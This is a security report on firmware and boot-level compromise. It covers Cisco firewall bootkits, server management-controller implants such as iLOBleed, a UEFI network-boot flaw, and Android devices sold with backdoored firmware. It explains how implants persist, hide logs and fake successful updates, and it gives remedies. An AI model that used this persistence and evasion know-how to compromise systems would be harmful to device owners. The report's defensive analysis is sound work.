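Cisco published its findings and fixes for the flaws on September 25, 2025. The intruders had combined two of the flaws, with severity scores of 9.9 and 6.5 out of 10, to take full control of a firewall over the internet without a password. That day, CISA (2025) ordered US federal agencies to find all their Cisco firewalls in the affected families and send in memory files for analysis by the end of the next day.

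*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), an analysis of the malware by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes two programs. RayInitiator is a bootkit in the firewall's bootloader that survives reboots and upgrades. It loads LINE VIPER, a spying tool that runs in memory. LINE VIPER can record network traffic, collect the commands that administrators type, suppress log entries and let the intruders' own devices into the VPN without the usual checks. Only RayInitiator has to stay on the device, because the intruders can send LINE VIPER again after a restart.

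Both the intruders and Cisco's later repair changed the boot code, which Cisco calls ROMMON. The code is therefore more like the contents of a Jetson's boot flash than those of its boot ROM, although CISA describes the attack as a manipulation of read-only memory.

Keeping the software up to date would not have kept the intruders out, because the versions that the analysed samples targeted were fully patched at the time of the investigation. The intruders also built a separate copy of the malware for each victim, so searching for it by hash would not have helped, and NCSC published no hashes for that reason. Comparing the boot code's hash with that of the genuine version would have exposed the change, whichever copy was present.

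The implant may also have been in use for a long time. Cisco linked the attacks with high confidence to the group behind ArcaneDoor, a spying campaign against firewalls that it had reported in early 2024. CISA's *ED 25-03*, the emergency directive to federal agencies, adds that the group had been able to alter ASA boot code since at least 2024.

### Which models had altered boot code

Within the 5500-X series, the compromised models and the models without secure boot were the same ones.

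| ASA 5500-X models | Secure boot | Last date of support | Observed by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5512-X, 5515-X | No | August 31, 2022 | Compromised |
| 5585-X | No | May 31, 2023 | Compromised |
| 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X | No | September 30, 2025 | Compromised |
| 5506-X, 5506H-X, 5506W-X, 5508-X, 5516-X | Yes | August 31, 2026 | No compromise |

Cisco found altered boot code on some compromised devices, but only on models without secure boot. It had seen no successful attack on its Firepower and Secure Firewall families, which all have secure boot.

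Secure boot may explain why the implant did not reach some models. Nothing checked the early boot code on the older models, whereas a model with secure boot should refuse to run a modified version. CISA wrote that secure boot on Firepower devices would detect this particular change. That statement is a judgement about how the hardware works, not a report of an attack that secure boot stopped.

### Why the comparison is weak evidence

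Secure boot does not stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw in a genuine program that is already running, and the protected models also ran the vulnerable software.

In 2025, Cisco saw no break-ins of any kind on the models with secure boot, and secure boot cannot account for that. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only have stopped the group from altering the boot code. LINE VIPER could still have run in the memory of any unpatched firewall the group broke into. Either the group had not attacked those models or nobody had noticed the break-ins.

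The group appears to have concentrated on the older devices. All the compromised firewalls ran release 9.12 or 9.14 of the ASA software, and the LINE VIPER samples were made for specific versions of those releases. Perhaps the intruders chose these models because they lacked secure boot, in which case secure boot protected the other models by deterring attacks. Or they may have chosen them because they knew the old software well. The table fits both explanations equally well.

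Investigators also examined the older devices more closely. CISA's directive required agencies to collect memory dumps from all internet-facing ASA hardware. Agencies only had to install updates on Firepower devices running Cisco's other firewall software, Firepower Threat Defense. An intruder on one of those Firepower devices was more likely to go unnoticed.

### FIRESTARTER, an implant on a model with secure boot

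CISA, which monitors the networks of US federal agencies, noticed suspicious connections on one agency's Firepower device. The device ran ASA software on hardware with secure boot. Investigators found a new implant, FIRESTARTER, which CISA and the NCSC made public on April 23, 2026. Fixed Intel's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026) reproduces their joint report.

CISA believes the intruders got in in early September 2025, probably through the same flaws used in the other attacks. They first loaded LINE VIPER and used it to open VPN sessions under accounts that the breached agency no longer used. LINE VIPER also gave them access to the firewall's administrator passwords, certificates and private keys. They added FIRESTARTER before September 25. The agency then installed Cisco's patches, which closed the flaws but did not remove the implant. In March 2026 the intruders used FIRESTARTER to load LINE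 VIPER again.

So at least one firewall with secure boot was already compromised when Cisco reported that it had seen none. Cisco's statement, repeated on its page as late as November, was accurate about what it had observed. But nobody had yet found the intruders on this device, and the lack of known cases had looked like evidence that firewalls with secure boot were protected.

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, attributes FIRESTARTER to UAT-4356, its name for the group behind ArcaneDoor. Much of the implant's code works like the last stage of RayInitiator. Neither Cisco nor CISA has named a country. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, researchers at the internet-scanning company Censys earlier found evidence that a group based in China was behind ArcaneDoor.

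According to Cisco, FIRESTARTER sits in the base operating system beneath the firewall software on Firepower and Secure Firewall devices, not in the boot code. During an orderly reboot, the implant saves a copy of itself and arranges for the device to run that copy at the next start. Once it is running again, it deletes the traces. Abruptly disconnecting the power removes FIRESTARTER because the implant has no time to save itself. This would not remove RayInitiator, which is stored in the bootloader.

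The 2026 reports therefore support only part of the original pattern. They describe no altered boot code on any Cisco model with secure boot, but an intruder did persist on one such model, a Firepower device, for about six months and through a round of security updates. Secure boot may have worked as designed on that device, because the intruder hid in software that starts after the boot code.

FIRESTARTER may be mild evidence in favour of secure boot. The group already had a bootkit but used a much more fragile implant here, which it probably would not have done if altering the boot code had been as easy. However, Firepower hardware differs from the old ASA hardware, so a bootkit for it would have taken new work even without secure boot. CISA had also seen only one successful FIRESTARTER infection, which is very little to generalize from. Cisco lists the whole 5500-X series, including the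 five protected models, as unaffected by FIRESTARTER, and the reports mention no other compromise of those five.

### Cleaning the firewalls

For the older models, Cisco built the repair into its software update. When a firewall starts the fixed release, the software checks the boot code. If it detects RayInitiator's changes, it removes them, writes a log file and immediately restarts the device into a clean system. NCSC New Zealand's *Multiple vulnerabilities affecting Cisco ASA devices* (2025) told owners to look for this file and for warnings during the first start after the upgrade, since either could mean the implant had been there. Cisco asks customers who find the file to send it in for examination.

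This is convenient because nobody has to open the case or connect a programmer to the chip. But like any repair that runs on top of suspect firmware, it is less certain than one made from outside, and a different implant could in principle interfere with it. Cisco promises only to remove the mechanism "observed in this attack campaign". The 5585-X is also among the compromised models, but Cisco does not list it as getting the automatic repair. An owner of a 5585-X would do better to replace it.

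Repairing the boot code does not stop intruders from using passwords and keys they have already copied. An intruder with an administrator's password can log in to a clean firewall, and one with the firewall's private key may be able to impersonate it. Cisco therefore advises owners to treat the entire configuration as untrusted after a suspected compromise. They should install the fixed release, reset the device to its factory settings, and then set it up from scratch with new passwords, certificates and keys. The order matters because LINE VIPER could record commands as administrators typed them, so it might have captured any new passwords set before it was removed.

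The procedure for removing FIRESTARTER is different, and the official advice is not entirely consistent. Cisco strongly recommends reimaging the device with a newer release that addresses the implant. It mentions unplugging only as a stopgap, because cutting the power can corrupt the disk. The joint report from CISA and the NCSC calls unplugging the only way to remove the implant's persistence, and says to disconnect every power source, including backup supplies, for a full minute. An owner can reasonably unplug the firewall first and then reimage it.

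Before cutting the power, the owner should save the contents of memory. FIRESTARTER deletes its files while it runs and leaves no useful log entries, so a power cut can destroy the best evidence along with the implant. CISA told federal agencies to collect memory dumps and wait for instructions before restarting or patching anything.

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, told even providers that found no sign of infection to install the updates and then physically unplug their firewalls. SecurityWeek gives April 30, one week after the announcement, as the deadline for federal agencies to carry out such resets. The precaution makes sense because the published signs of infection are unreliable. Cisco warns that the implant's process can appear under another name, and that a genuine process sometimes gets stuck and looks like an infection.

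Cutting all power to a robot would be harder, because many have built-in batteries. Unplugging the charger does not turn the robot off, and the switch on the case may only begin an orderly shutdown. Against an implant like FIRESTARTER, a technician would also have to disconnect the battery.

### Old hardware that cannot gain secure boot

Cisco released the compromised models in 2012 and announced their end of life in 2020. The last of them left support on September 30, 2025, five days after the attacks became public. Cisco repaired the software even on models that had been out of support for three years, but it could not add secure boot to them.

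The first check has to be built into the hardware, as it is in the Jetson's boot ROM and fuses. The check in Cisco's fixed release runs in software that loads later, so it can detect altered boot code but cannot prevent that code from running first.

An owner can easily overlook this weakness because Cisco decided not to assign the missing secure boot a CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to track known flaws. A scanner that searches only for CVE numbers could report no flaws on a fully updated 5525-X. To find such devices, the owner needs an inventory that records which hardware has secure boot and when support ends.

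CISA required federal agencies to permanently disconnect, by September 30, 2025, all models whose support ended on or before that date, even if the memory dump showed no compromise. An agency that could not manage without such a firewall had to install the latest fixes, justify the need and submit a plan for retiring it. The NCSC recommends replacing or upgrading obsolete devices where feasible.

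Secure boot does not keep an old device safe indefinitely. The protected 5500-X models reached their last date of support on August 31, 2026. If someone finds another flaw in their software, owners may never get a patch, and secure boot will still let the flawed version run.

Robots and cameras that stay in service for a decade or more will face the same problem. Some owners won't be able to afford a replacement, or won't find one that fits the rest of the installation. They can still make the first break-in harder. For firewalls that could not be updated immediately, Cisco's temporary measure was to switch off the vulnerable VPN services, which also cut off remote access. The equivalent for a robot is to keep its remote-control and maintenance services off the public internet. This would not have protected the firewalls for long, because they were used to provide remote access, but few robots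 need to accept connections from strangers.

A buyer has more options than an owner. Before ordering a robot, a buyer can ask whether the hardware verifies its first rewritable boot code, whether the maker has turned that check on, and how many years the maker will supply updates. The maker can extend the support period later, but it cannot add missing verification hardware to a robot it has already delivered.

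## Management controllers and boot firmware in AI servers

The servers that AI companies use to train and run their models each have at least two computers to clean, while each Cisco firewall had one. The main computer runs the customer's work. The management controller, also called a baseboard management controller (BMC), is a small separate computer that can control the server even when it is off. Both start from firmware that a reinstall leaves in place.

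### A second computer on the board

Administrators may look after thousands of servers in a building they rarely enter, so they need a way to restart or reinstall a crashed machine remotely. The management controller lets them do this without relying on the server's operating system. The server maker HPE calls its version Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), and Padvish's *What is iLO?* explains that it gives remote control even when the server is offline.

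According to TechTarget's *Threat actors target HPE iLO hardware with rootkit attack*, HPE's iLO management controller has its own ARM processor and operating system, so it can run while the server is off. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that it also has its own storage, memory and network card. The controller can therefore start without the server's drives, and an administrator can reach it when the main system has lost its connection.

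Reinstalling a server's operating system overwrites the main drives, but the management controller's firmware is stored elsewhere. Firmware in a robot's motor also survives a reinstall, but a management controller has power over the whole machine rather than one joint. According to Secplicity, iLO can turn the server on and off and change its hardware and firmware settings. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) describes such firmware as outside the operating system's control, with full access to the server's resources. Security software running on the server normally can't inspect this firmware.

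### iLOBleed and the updates that never happened

On December 28, 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported the first implant found in the firmware of iLO controllers, which it named iLOBleed. Intruders had used it since 2020, and The Record reports that they wiped the servers of Iranian organizations with it.

Like any code in the controller, the iLOBleed implant survived a reinstallation of the operating system. When an administrator tried to update the controller's own firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update, simulated the upgrade on the controller's web page and then displayed the new version number. Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware* quotes Amnpardaz's conclusion that the implant "cannot be removed by firmware upgrades".

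The web page's design exposed the deception. HPE had changed it between versions, but the intruders had not copied the new design, so an infected controller showed a new version number on an old-looking page. Hulshof's *DIVD-2021-00039*, a notice from a Dutch institute that warns owners of vulnerable systems, describes the same mismatch.

The clue is useful, but the intruders could have removed it by copying one more image. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* calls detection challenging because the implant reports successful updates that never took place. An inventory program that collects version numbers from every controller would have listed the infected ones as up to date. Reading the controller's flash chip from outside and comparing the hash of its contents with that of the genuine firmware is more reliable.

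According to SecurityWeek, the intruders appear to have got in through iLO flaws that researchers had already published. HPE (2022) stated that the flaw affected only iLO 4 and that it had released fixes in 2017. Installing the update then would have closed this route about three years before the first known attacks, but an update attempted after infection would have appeared to succeed without changing anything.

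Hulshof's notice recommends updating iLO to the latest official release. That is good advice for a clean controller, but an infected one needs its flash rewritten from outside or its board replaced. The notice also lists iLO 4 "and earlier versions" as affected, but HPE excludes iLO 2 and iLO 3 by name and is better placed to know which of its products contain the flawed code.

The intruders used a well-hidden implant to destroy data, which is odd because a wiped server attracts attention at once. Perhaps they wanted to be able to wipe the server again after its owner had rebuilt it. Nobody has established who they were. SecurityWeek considers a state-backed group likely because the implant is sophisticated, but that is weak evidence. Amnpardaz shared no further information about the victims.

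### Exploited flaws without a published implant

iLOBleed is the one confirmed implant among the controller cases here. The others are flaws, and for only one of them is there official confirmation that intruders have used it.

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, the management controller software that the firmware supplier AMI provides to several server makers. It lets an attacker bypass the login remotely, and AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw on March 11, 2025, and confirmed it on machines including HPE's Cray XD670, a server built for AI training.

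On June 25, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. US federal agencies had until July 16 to apply the maker's remedy or, if there was none, stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue.

A listing confirms that somebody has used a flaw, but doesn't identify the attackers or describe what they left behind. Intruders who get past a controller's login may install altered firmware, or may only restart the server or steal data. Nobody has published an implant from these attacks. Eclypsium, which sells firmware protection, sees the listing as validation of a "paradigm shift in attacker behavior", but one entry is weak evidence of such a shift.

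The findings on Supermicro's controllers bear more directly on persistence, because they concern the check meant to keep out altered firmware. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw, found by NVIDIA's security researchers, in how its controllers verified the signature on new firmware. In September, the firmware security company Binarly reported a way around the fix and a second flaw. Either could lead the controller to accept an altered image as genuine, and the second also defeated the controller's hardware root of trust.

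The flaws Binarly found require administrator access to the controller, so their severity scores are much lower than the 10 for MegaRAC. But these scores mostly reflect how easily an intruder can cause damage, not how long the intruder can stay. A patch ends the problem if someone exploited a login flaw and changed nothing, but firmware installed through a faulty signature check is still there after the patch and may control what the next update does. Binarly demonstrated the flaws in a laboratory, and no attack using them is publicly known.

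TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in August 2026, in management controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Scans found 86,000 management controllers reachable from the internet. These were not necessarily compromised, but there is seldom a good reason to expose a controller to the internet, since administrators can reach it through a separate internal network.

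### The UEFI flaw of October 2026

The main computer in a server has its own boot flash with UEFI, like a PC. Most makers start from EDK II, an open-source version of this firmware maintained by the TianoCore project. According to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which carries an extract from Ars Technica, virtually all firmware suppliers use EDK II extensively, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. A flaw in it can therefore affect products from competing companies.

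On October 22, 2026, TianoCore published an advisory on such a flaw, CVE-2026-97631, with a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. The flaw is in the code for network booting, in which a machine loads its operating system from another computer instead of its own drive. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine over the network in the short period while it is booting this way. The attack is certain to cause a crash that stops the start-up, but to run code, the attacker also has to know which firmware build the machine uses.

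In a laboratory, Google's researchers made a test machine start an unsigned operating system with secure boot switched on. The machine's firmware was genuine, but the attack altered it in memory while it was running, so it no longer enforced the check on the next boot stage.

The attacker's code runs only once, so it is not an implant, but the Ars Technica extract explains that it can allow other programs to run at every start. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that no attacks were known as of December 2, but that exploit code is already public.

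Baran (2026), in *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers*, notes that data centres often install and rebuild servers in bulk by network booting, so an attacker gets a new chance to exploit this flaw with every rebuild. This is awkward for server owners because reimaging, the usual remedy for an intrusion, can itself expose the server to attack.

#### Who is affected

The advisory lists the main development version of EDK II as of September 14, 2026 as affected. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's finding that the faulty code dates from April 2008 and was in every EDK II release until the fix. Firmware makers have copied from those releases all along. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) therefore almost certainly reads the advisory too narrowly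 when it takes it to cover only the few systems that run "a specific development build". The owner of any server that boots over a network should assume that it is affected until its maker says otherwise.

In those years, maintainers revised the code four times, auditors reviewed it, and several projects tested it automatically with malformed input. Nobody had been responsible for maintaining that part of EDK II since mid-2023. Two AI systems then found the flaw independently within a few months of each other.

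| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Google's firmware security team finds the flaw with its Gemini models |
| Early September 2026 | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it from the source code alone |
| September 2026 | AMI publishes a proposed fix that describes the flaw |
| October 15, 2026 | The fix enters EDK II |
| October 22, 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| November 11 to 13, 2026 | Dates of HPE's fixed firmware builds |
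| January 2027 | Date that the discoverers had planned for disclosure |

#### What the fix requires

Google and Anthropic had agreed to keep the flaw secret until January so that makers could prepare. That plan ended when AMI publicly proposed a fix, because a capable attacker can work out a flaw by studying its fix. HPE's first repaired builds, listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), are dated at least six weeks after AMI's proposal.

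The corrected source code protects a server only after a firmware supplier such as AMI adopts it, the server maker builds and tests an update for each model, and the owner installs that update and restarts the server. In *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic expects that this could take months. Baran found that TianoCore's public advisory still described the flaw as unpatched after the fix had entered the code.

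Owners can also find it hard to tell whether a fix applies to them. The UEFI shell weakness of September 2026 took a slightly different form in Cisco's UCS servers, so Cisco gave it its own CVE number. CERT/CC lists Cisco as "not affected" under both original numbers. An owner who searched only for those numbers would have missed that the servers needed an update.

Until an update for the network boot flaw arrives, owners can switch off network booting on machines that don't need it. For the rest, they can do the installation on a network that outsiders and customers can't reach. The flaw remains in the firmware, but an attacker can't use it without reaching the machine while it boots.

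### When the next customer inherits the firmware

A cloud company rents the same server to one customer after another. Most customers get a virtual machine, a simulated computer that normally has no access to the real hardware's firmware. Others rent the whole server (called bare metal) and have administrator rights on it. When a bare-metal customer leaves, the company wipes the drives, but a change to the management controller's firmware could remain.

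In 2019, Eclypsium tested whether changes to a management controller would persist after a rented bare-metal server was returned to IBM. Its researchers changed a single harmless bit in the controller's firmware and added a user account to the controller, then returned the server and rented it again. IBM's cleaning procedure had removed the account but not the changed bit. IBM responded by reinstalling the factory firmware on all its controllers before passing servers on, including controllers that already reported the current version.

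The experiment demonstrated a weakness but did not involve a hostile customer. The later discovery of iLOBleed confirmed that it was wise to include controllers that seemed up to date. A cloud company therefore needs a way to write and verify firmware without relying on the version already installed.

The stakes are higher for AI servers mainly because of what the next customer puts on them. The weights of a leading model may represent an enormous investment, and they fit on a few drives. Someone who controls the server's firmware might copy the weights or interfere with the training that produces them. AI servers are also too expensive to discard on suspicion, so operators are under strong pressure to clean and reuse them.

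### Firmware requirements for AI accelerators

The accelerators in an AI server, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, also have firmware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a voluntary standard, proposes requirements for these chips. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, means protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. The standard is meant to let leading AI laboratories reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

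The draft starts from the assumption that an intruder may already control the host, meaning the rest of the server. The accelerator therefore has to protect itself, and the draft asks for these features:

- a root of trust inside the accelerator, with an identity set in hardware, secure storage for keys and the ability to attest to its own state
- verification that only authorized code runs on the accelerator
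- memory isolation under the accelerator's own control, so that it can refuse the host access whatever software the host runs
- encryption of the data that passes between accelerators
- protection against physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted during computation

The strictest rules apply in "weight enclaves", the draft's term for isolated areas for systems that directly handle the most sensitive models. The accelerators there may run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Data arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it.

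With these features in place, an intruder in the management controller or in UEFI should not be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The intruder could still turn the server off or wipe its drives, as the users of iLOBleed did. According to the draft, current accelerators also cannot stop someone from extracting data by combining operations that are each authorized on their own.

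Current products also fall short of the list. Thiergart and colleagues observe that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, not on the accelerator itself. Makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the dependence on the main processor and has the accelerator's firmware attest to the sequence of tasks it runs.

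A laboratory can't add such features to accelerators it already owns, just as Cisco couldn't add secure boot to its old firewalls. The draft therefore advises laboratories to approach chip makers while a new accelerator is still at the architecture stage, years before they can buy it.

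## Android devices sold with a backdoor in their firmware

In some Android devices, the maker's own software contains a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to control the device. Installing genuine firmware from the maker is therefore not part of the cure, unlike in the earlier cases, where the implants got onto devices after the makers had finished them.

Android makers use "firmware" more broadly than PC makers do, to mean the whole software image they install, including the operating system. Most of the image sits on the main storage chip, in a system partition that the owner normally can't change. A factory reset erases the owner's apps and data but doesn't change that partition. An official reinstall overwrites it with the maker's image again. The owner of an infected PC can get a clean copy of the operating system from Microsoft or a Linux project, but the maker is often the only source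 of system software for a cheap television box.

### BADBOX 2.0

*Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (Abel, Agnese and colleagues, 2025) describes BADBOX 2.0, a botnet (a network of infected devices under common control) that the authors investigated for the fraud-prevention company HUMAN. The infected devices were cheap tablets, television boxes, digital projectors and car entertainment systems. The FBI also listed digital picture frames in a public notice on June 5, 2025. All the devices that HUMAN identified came from mainland China and ran the open-source version of Android, which manufacturers can use without submitting their products to Google's tests.

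Some of the devices came with the backdoor in the maker's image, some fetched it from the operators' server when the buyer first switched them on, and others got it from apps in unofficial stores. The FBI also warned of backdoored apps that buyers had to download during set-up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns Smart Home Users of Badbox 2.0 Botnet Threat*. A factory reset may remove an app that the owner downloaded, but it leaves a pre-installed backdoor in place. The infected apps also worked as advertised (a screen-casting app did cast the screen), so owners had little reason to suspect them.

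The operators made money by loading advertisements in hidden windows and clicking on them. They also sold access to the owners' internet connections as residential proxies, which make a stranger's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Criminals use such proxies to take over accounts, create fake ones and spread malware. The digital rights group EFF notes that this can put the owners at risk from the authorities. Abel and colleagues stress that the operators could load any program they wanted and chose fraud for business reasons.

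Estimates of the network's size differ widely:

| Date | Devices | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 74,000 | Devices in the original BADBOX that HUMAN observed |
| December 2024 | More than 30,000 | BADBOX devices that Germany cut off from their operators |
| Shortly afterwards | More than 190,000 | A larger BADBOX botnet |
| January 2025 | More than 1 million | HUMAN's worldwide estimate for BADBOX 2.0 |
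| March 2025 | More than 83,000 | The part of BADBOX 2.0 that one group of operators controlled |
| July 2025 | More than 10 million | Google's figure for BADBOX 2.0 when it announced its lawsuit |

HUMAN observes infected devices through its fraud-protection platform, so its total is an estimate. The figure of 83,000 is more exact because it comes from information on the operators' own servers, but it covers only part of the network. The last figure, from Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), is ten times HUMAN's estimate of six months earlier. The network may have grown, but it is unlikely to have grown tenfold while several companies were working to dismantle it, so much of the difference probably comes from how each company counted.

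#### What the disruption achieved

TechRadar's *BadBox malware hit after infecting over 500,000 Android devices* reports that HUMAN and its partners removed dozens of malicious apps from Google's Play Store and banned their developers. They also sinkholed the traffic of hundreds of thousands of devices, redirecting it from the operators' servers to ones the operators don't control. Google closed the advertising accounts linked to the fraud and then sued the operators in a federal court in New York.

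Abel and colleagues call the disruption partial. Sinkholing cuts the operators off, but the backdoor stays in the firmware and may work again if it can reach another server. Germany had sinkholed part of the original BADBOX in December 2024, but SecurityWeek reports that researchers found the larger botnet soon afterwards.

In November 2026, HUMAN disrupted a third version, BADBOX 3.0. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it produced about 40 billion ad requests a day at its peak. BADBOX 3.0 also included a proxy network that HUMAN believes is the one from BADBOX 2.0 under a new name. The operators may have infected new boxes, so this doesn't show that the old ones became active again.

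### Keenadu and the signed tablet images

The BADBOX 2.0 investigators started from the operators' servers and then obtained devices to examine. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer*, published in February 2026, describes Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of tablets from several brands. Kaspersky examined a tablet maker's firmware version by version, so it could say much more than the BADBOX 2.0 investigators about how a backdoor gets into an official image.

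The Keenadu backdoor sits in a library of shared code that every Android app loads when it starts. A copy therefore runs inside every app, where it can access the app's data despite the barriers Android puts between apps. The operators used it mainly for advertising fraud and redirecting people's web searches. Some owners complained that their tablets were adding items to online shopping carts on their own.

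Kaspersky counted 13,715 users worldwide who had encountered Keenadu or its modules, most of them in Russia, Japan, Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands. The number comes from Kaspersky's products, so the real total is probably higher. The British security company Sophos also detected Keenadu activity on Android devices in late February 2026.

#### How the backdoor entered the images

Kaspersky's researchers found public complaints from owners of Alldocube tablets about suspicious network traffic. Alldocube publishes its firmware for download, so they unpacked the August 18, 2023, image for the iPlay 50 mini Pro and found Keenadu in it. All later versions for that model were infected too, including those released after Alldocube publicly acknowledged malware in one of its tablets.

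The first firmware for a related model, the iPlay 50 mini Pro NFE, was dated November 7, 2023, and did not contain Keenadu. Every later version that Kaspersky examined did, up to the one from May 20, 2024, so an owner who installed the official updates would have infected a clean tablet. The FBI's notice on BADBOX 2.0 recommends keeping firmware up to date, which is usually good advice but would have done harm here.

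All the Alldocube images had valid signatures. An intruder who had broken into only the update server could not have produced them, because the private signing key should not be there. Kaspersky therefore considers it highly probable that the backdoor entered during the build, when the maker's computers combine source code and ready-made libraries into an image that is then signed.

The firmware's source files included the malicious code as a ready-made library. Its name suggested a component from the chip supplier MediaTek, but MediaTek's products have no such component. Kaspersky concludes that someone compromised one stage of the supply chain and that the tablet brands may not have known. It does not name the compromised company.

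Kaspersky notified the other manufacturers. Alldocube later issued new firmware and asked Kaspersky to check it, and Kaspersky confirmed that the versions it received were clean.

### What a signature proves

In simplified form, a maker builds an image *m* from its own source code *c* and a set of libraries *l* from other companies:

*m* = Build(*c*, *l*)

The maker then signs the hash of *m*, and the device checks only *m* against that signature, not *c* or *l*. If one of the libraries is malicious, the implant is already in *m* when the maker signs it, so every device accepts *m*.

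A maker's signature on a firmware image does not prove that the image is harmless, or even that anyone at the company inspected its contents. Keenadu's developers also sign their malicious modules. Their backdoor checks every module it downloads and runs only those signed with the developers' key, which keeps rival criminals from using the backdoor to run their own modules.

Secure boot then makes the backdoor harder for the owner to remove. If a skilled owner replaces the infected library with a clean one, the image becomes *m*′, its hash no longer matches the signature, and a device that checks its system partition won't run it. The check cannot distinguish a repair from an attack, since the maker has approved neither. Deleting the library doesn't work either, because Android apps need it to run, and Kaspersky warns that a tablet without it would not boot.

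An owner can try to install clean firmware by hand if the device allows it, but Kaspersky warns that this can leave the device unusable. For the NFE tablet, the first official image is an obvious candidate because it is clean and signed. But a device with rollback protection may reject it as too old. Rollback protection is designed on the assumption that newer versions are safer, which was not true for this tablet.

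A clean update from the maker solves the problem for owners who install it. But the infected versions still have valid signatures, as the old Windows boot program did, so the maker should also revoke them so that nobody can reinstall them.

### A certified maker under suspicion

The tablet brands in the Keenadu case look like victims, but Google blames the manufacturer in the XCPE case of November 2026. *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (Google, 2026) states with "high confidence" that Videostrong, the Android device maker behind the MECOOL brand, deliberately built and ran a backdoor in more than 1.3 million television boxes and sold criminals access to them. *A major Android TV box maker just got busted by Google* (Simons, 2026) reports that MECOOL had not replied to a request for comment by the time of publication.

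Google had certified these boxes, unlike the BADBOX 2.0 devices. They passed Google's security tests because the malicious code loaded only after the first start. Arntz (2026) explains in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* that if someone uninstalled the backdoor, it reinstalled itself at the next restart from a copy on another partition. It could also switch off the Android feature that checks apps for malware.

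Google and its partners took down the servers that controlled the botnet, banned Videostrong from making certified devices and strengthened the firmware checks for certified television boxes. As with BADBOX 2.0, the backdoor remains in the boxes already sold. Arntz advises owners to disconnect a suspect box and ask the seller or manufacturer for clean firmware or a replacement. If Google is right about Videostrong, a replacement from another company is a much better choice than new firmware.

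### Checks before purchase and after infection

After BADBOX 3.0, HUMAN repeated its advice to choose familiar brands and check for Google's certification. Following this advice would have excluded the uncertified BADBOX 2.0 devices but not the MECOOL boxes. Sale by a reputable shop is even weaker evidence that a device is safe. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, found Superbox streaming boxes on sale at Best Buy and Walmart for around $400, although security experts warned that the boxes required software that relayed strangers' traffic through the buyer's network.

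The maker can check its suppliers more thoroughly than a buyer can. Before signing a firmware image, the maker can list every library in the image and ask each supplier to confirm the ones attributed to it. Asking MediaTek might have exposed the Keenadu library. This check only helps if the maker is honest and knows what its contractors put into the build.

Reproducible builds are another partial remedy. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source files with the same tools gets an identical image. Outsiders can then detect code secretly added on the maker's build computer, because their own image will have a different hash. But the Keenadu library was already among the source files, so both images would have contained the backdoor and their hashes would have matched. This check also requires the maker to publish its source files or show them to an inspector, and the suppliers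 of proprietary components may object.

Independent inspection of the finished image worked against Keenadu. It was possible because Alldocube publishes its firmware, which deserves some credit even though the firmware was infected. An inspector has to read the image of every version, since an update can add a backdoor to firmware that was clean when first released. The inspector also has to observe the running device, because XCPE fetched its malicious code after the first start. This observation has to last for months, because Keenadu's server sent no modules until two and a half months after the backdoor became active.

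Certification makes such inspection compulsory for makers that want Google's apps on their devices, and Google can ban a maker that cheats. XCPE is a serious failure of that system, though Google has since changed its tests. Certificates for other purposes don't replace this inspection. The NFE tablet met a strict standard for protecting films from copying but still contained Keenadu.

Replacing a single television box is the most practical remedy when its firmware contains a backdoor and no trustworthy clean image exists. Replacement is harder for a school or company with hundreds of devices, which may not know which ones to replace because Google has not published a full list of XCPE models. In the meantime, it can take the devices off the network.

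### Similarities to low-cost edge AI devices

BADBOX 2.0, Keenadu and XCPE involved television boxes, tablets and other consumer electronics, but no robots. However, low-cost cameras, robots and other edge AI devices are often made in a similar way. The company selling the device may buy the circuit board from one supplier and much of the software from another, then deliver all the software as a single image. The owner usually can't inspect or replace that image, and the device stays connected to the internet for years without anyone checking it.

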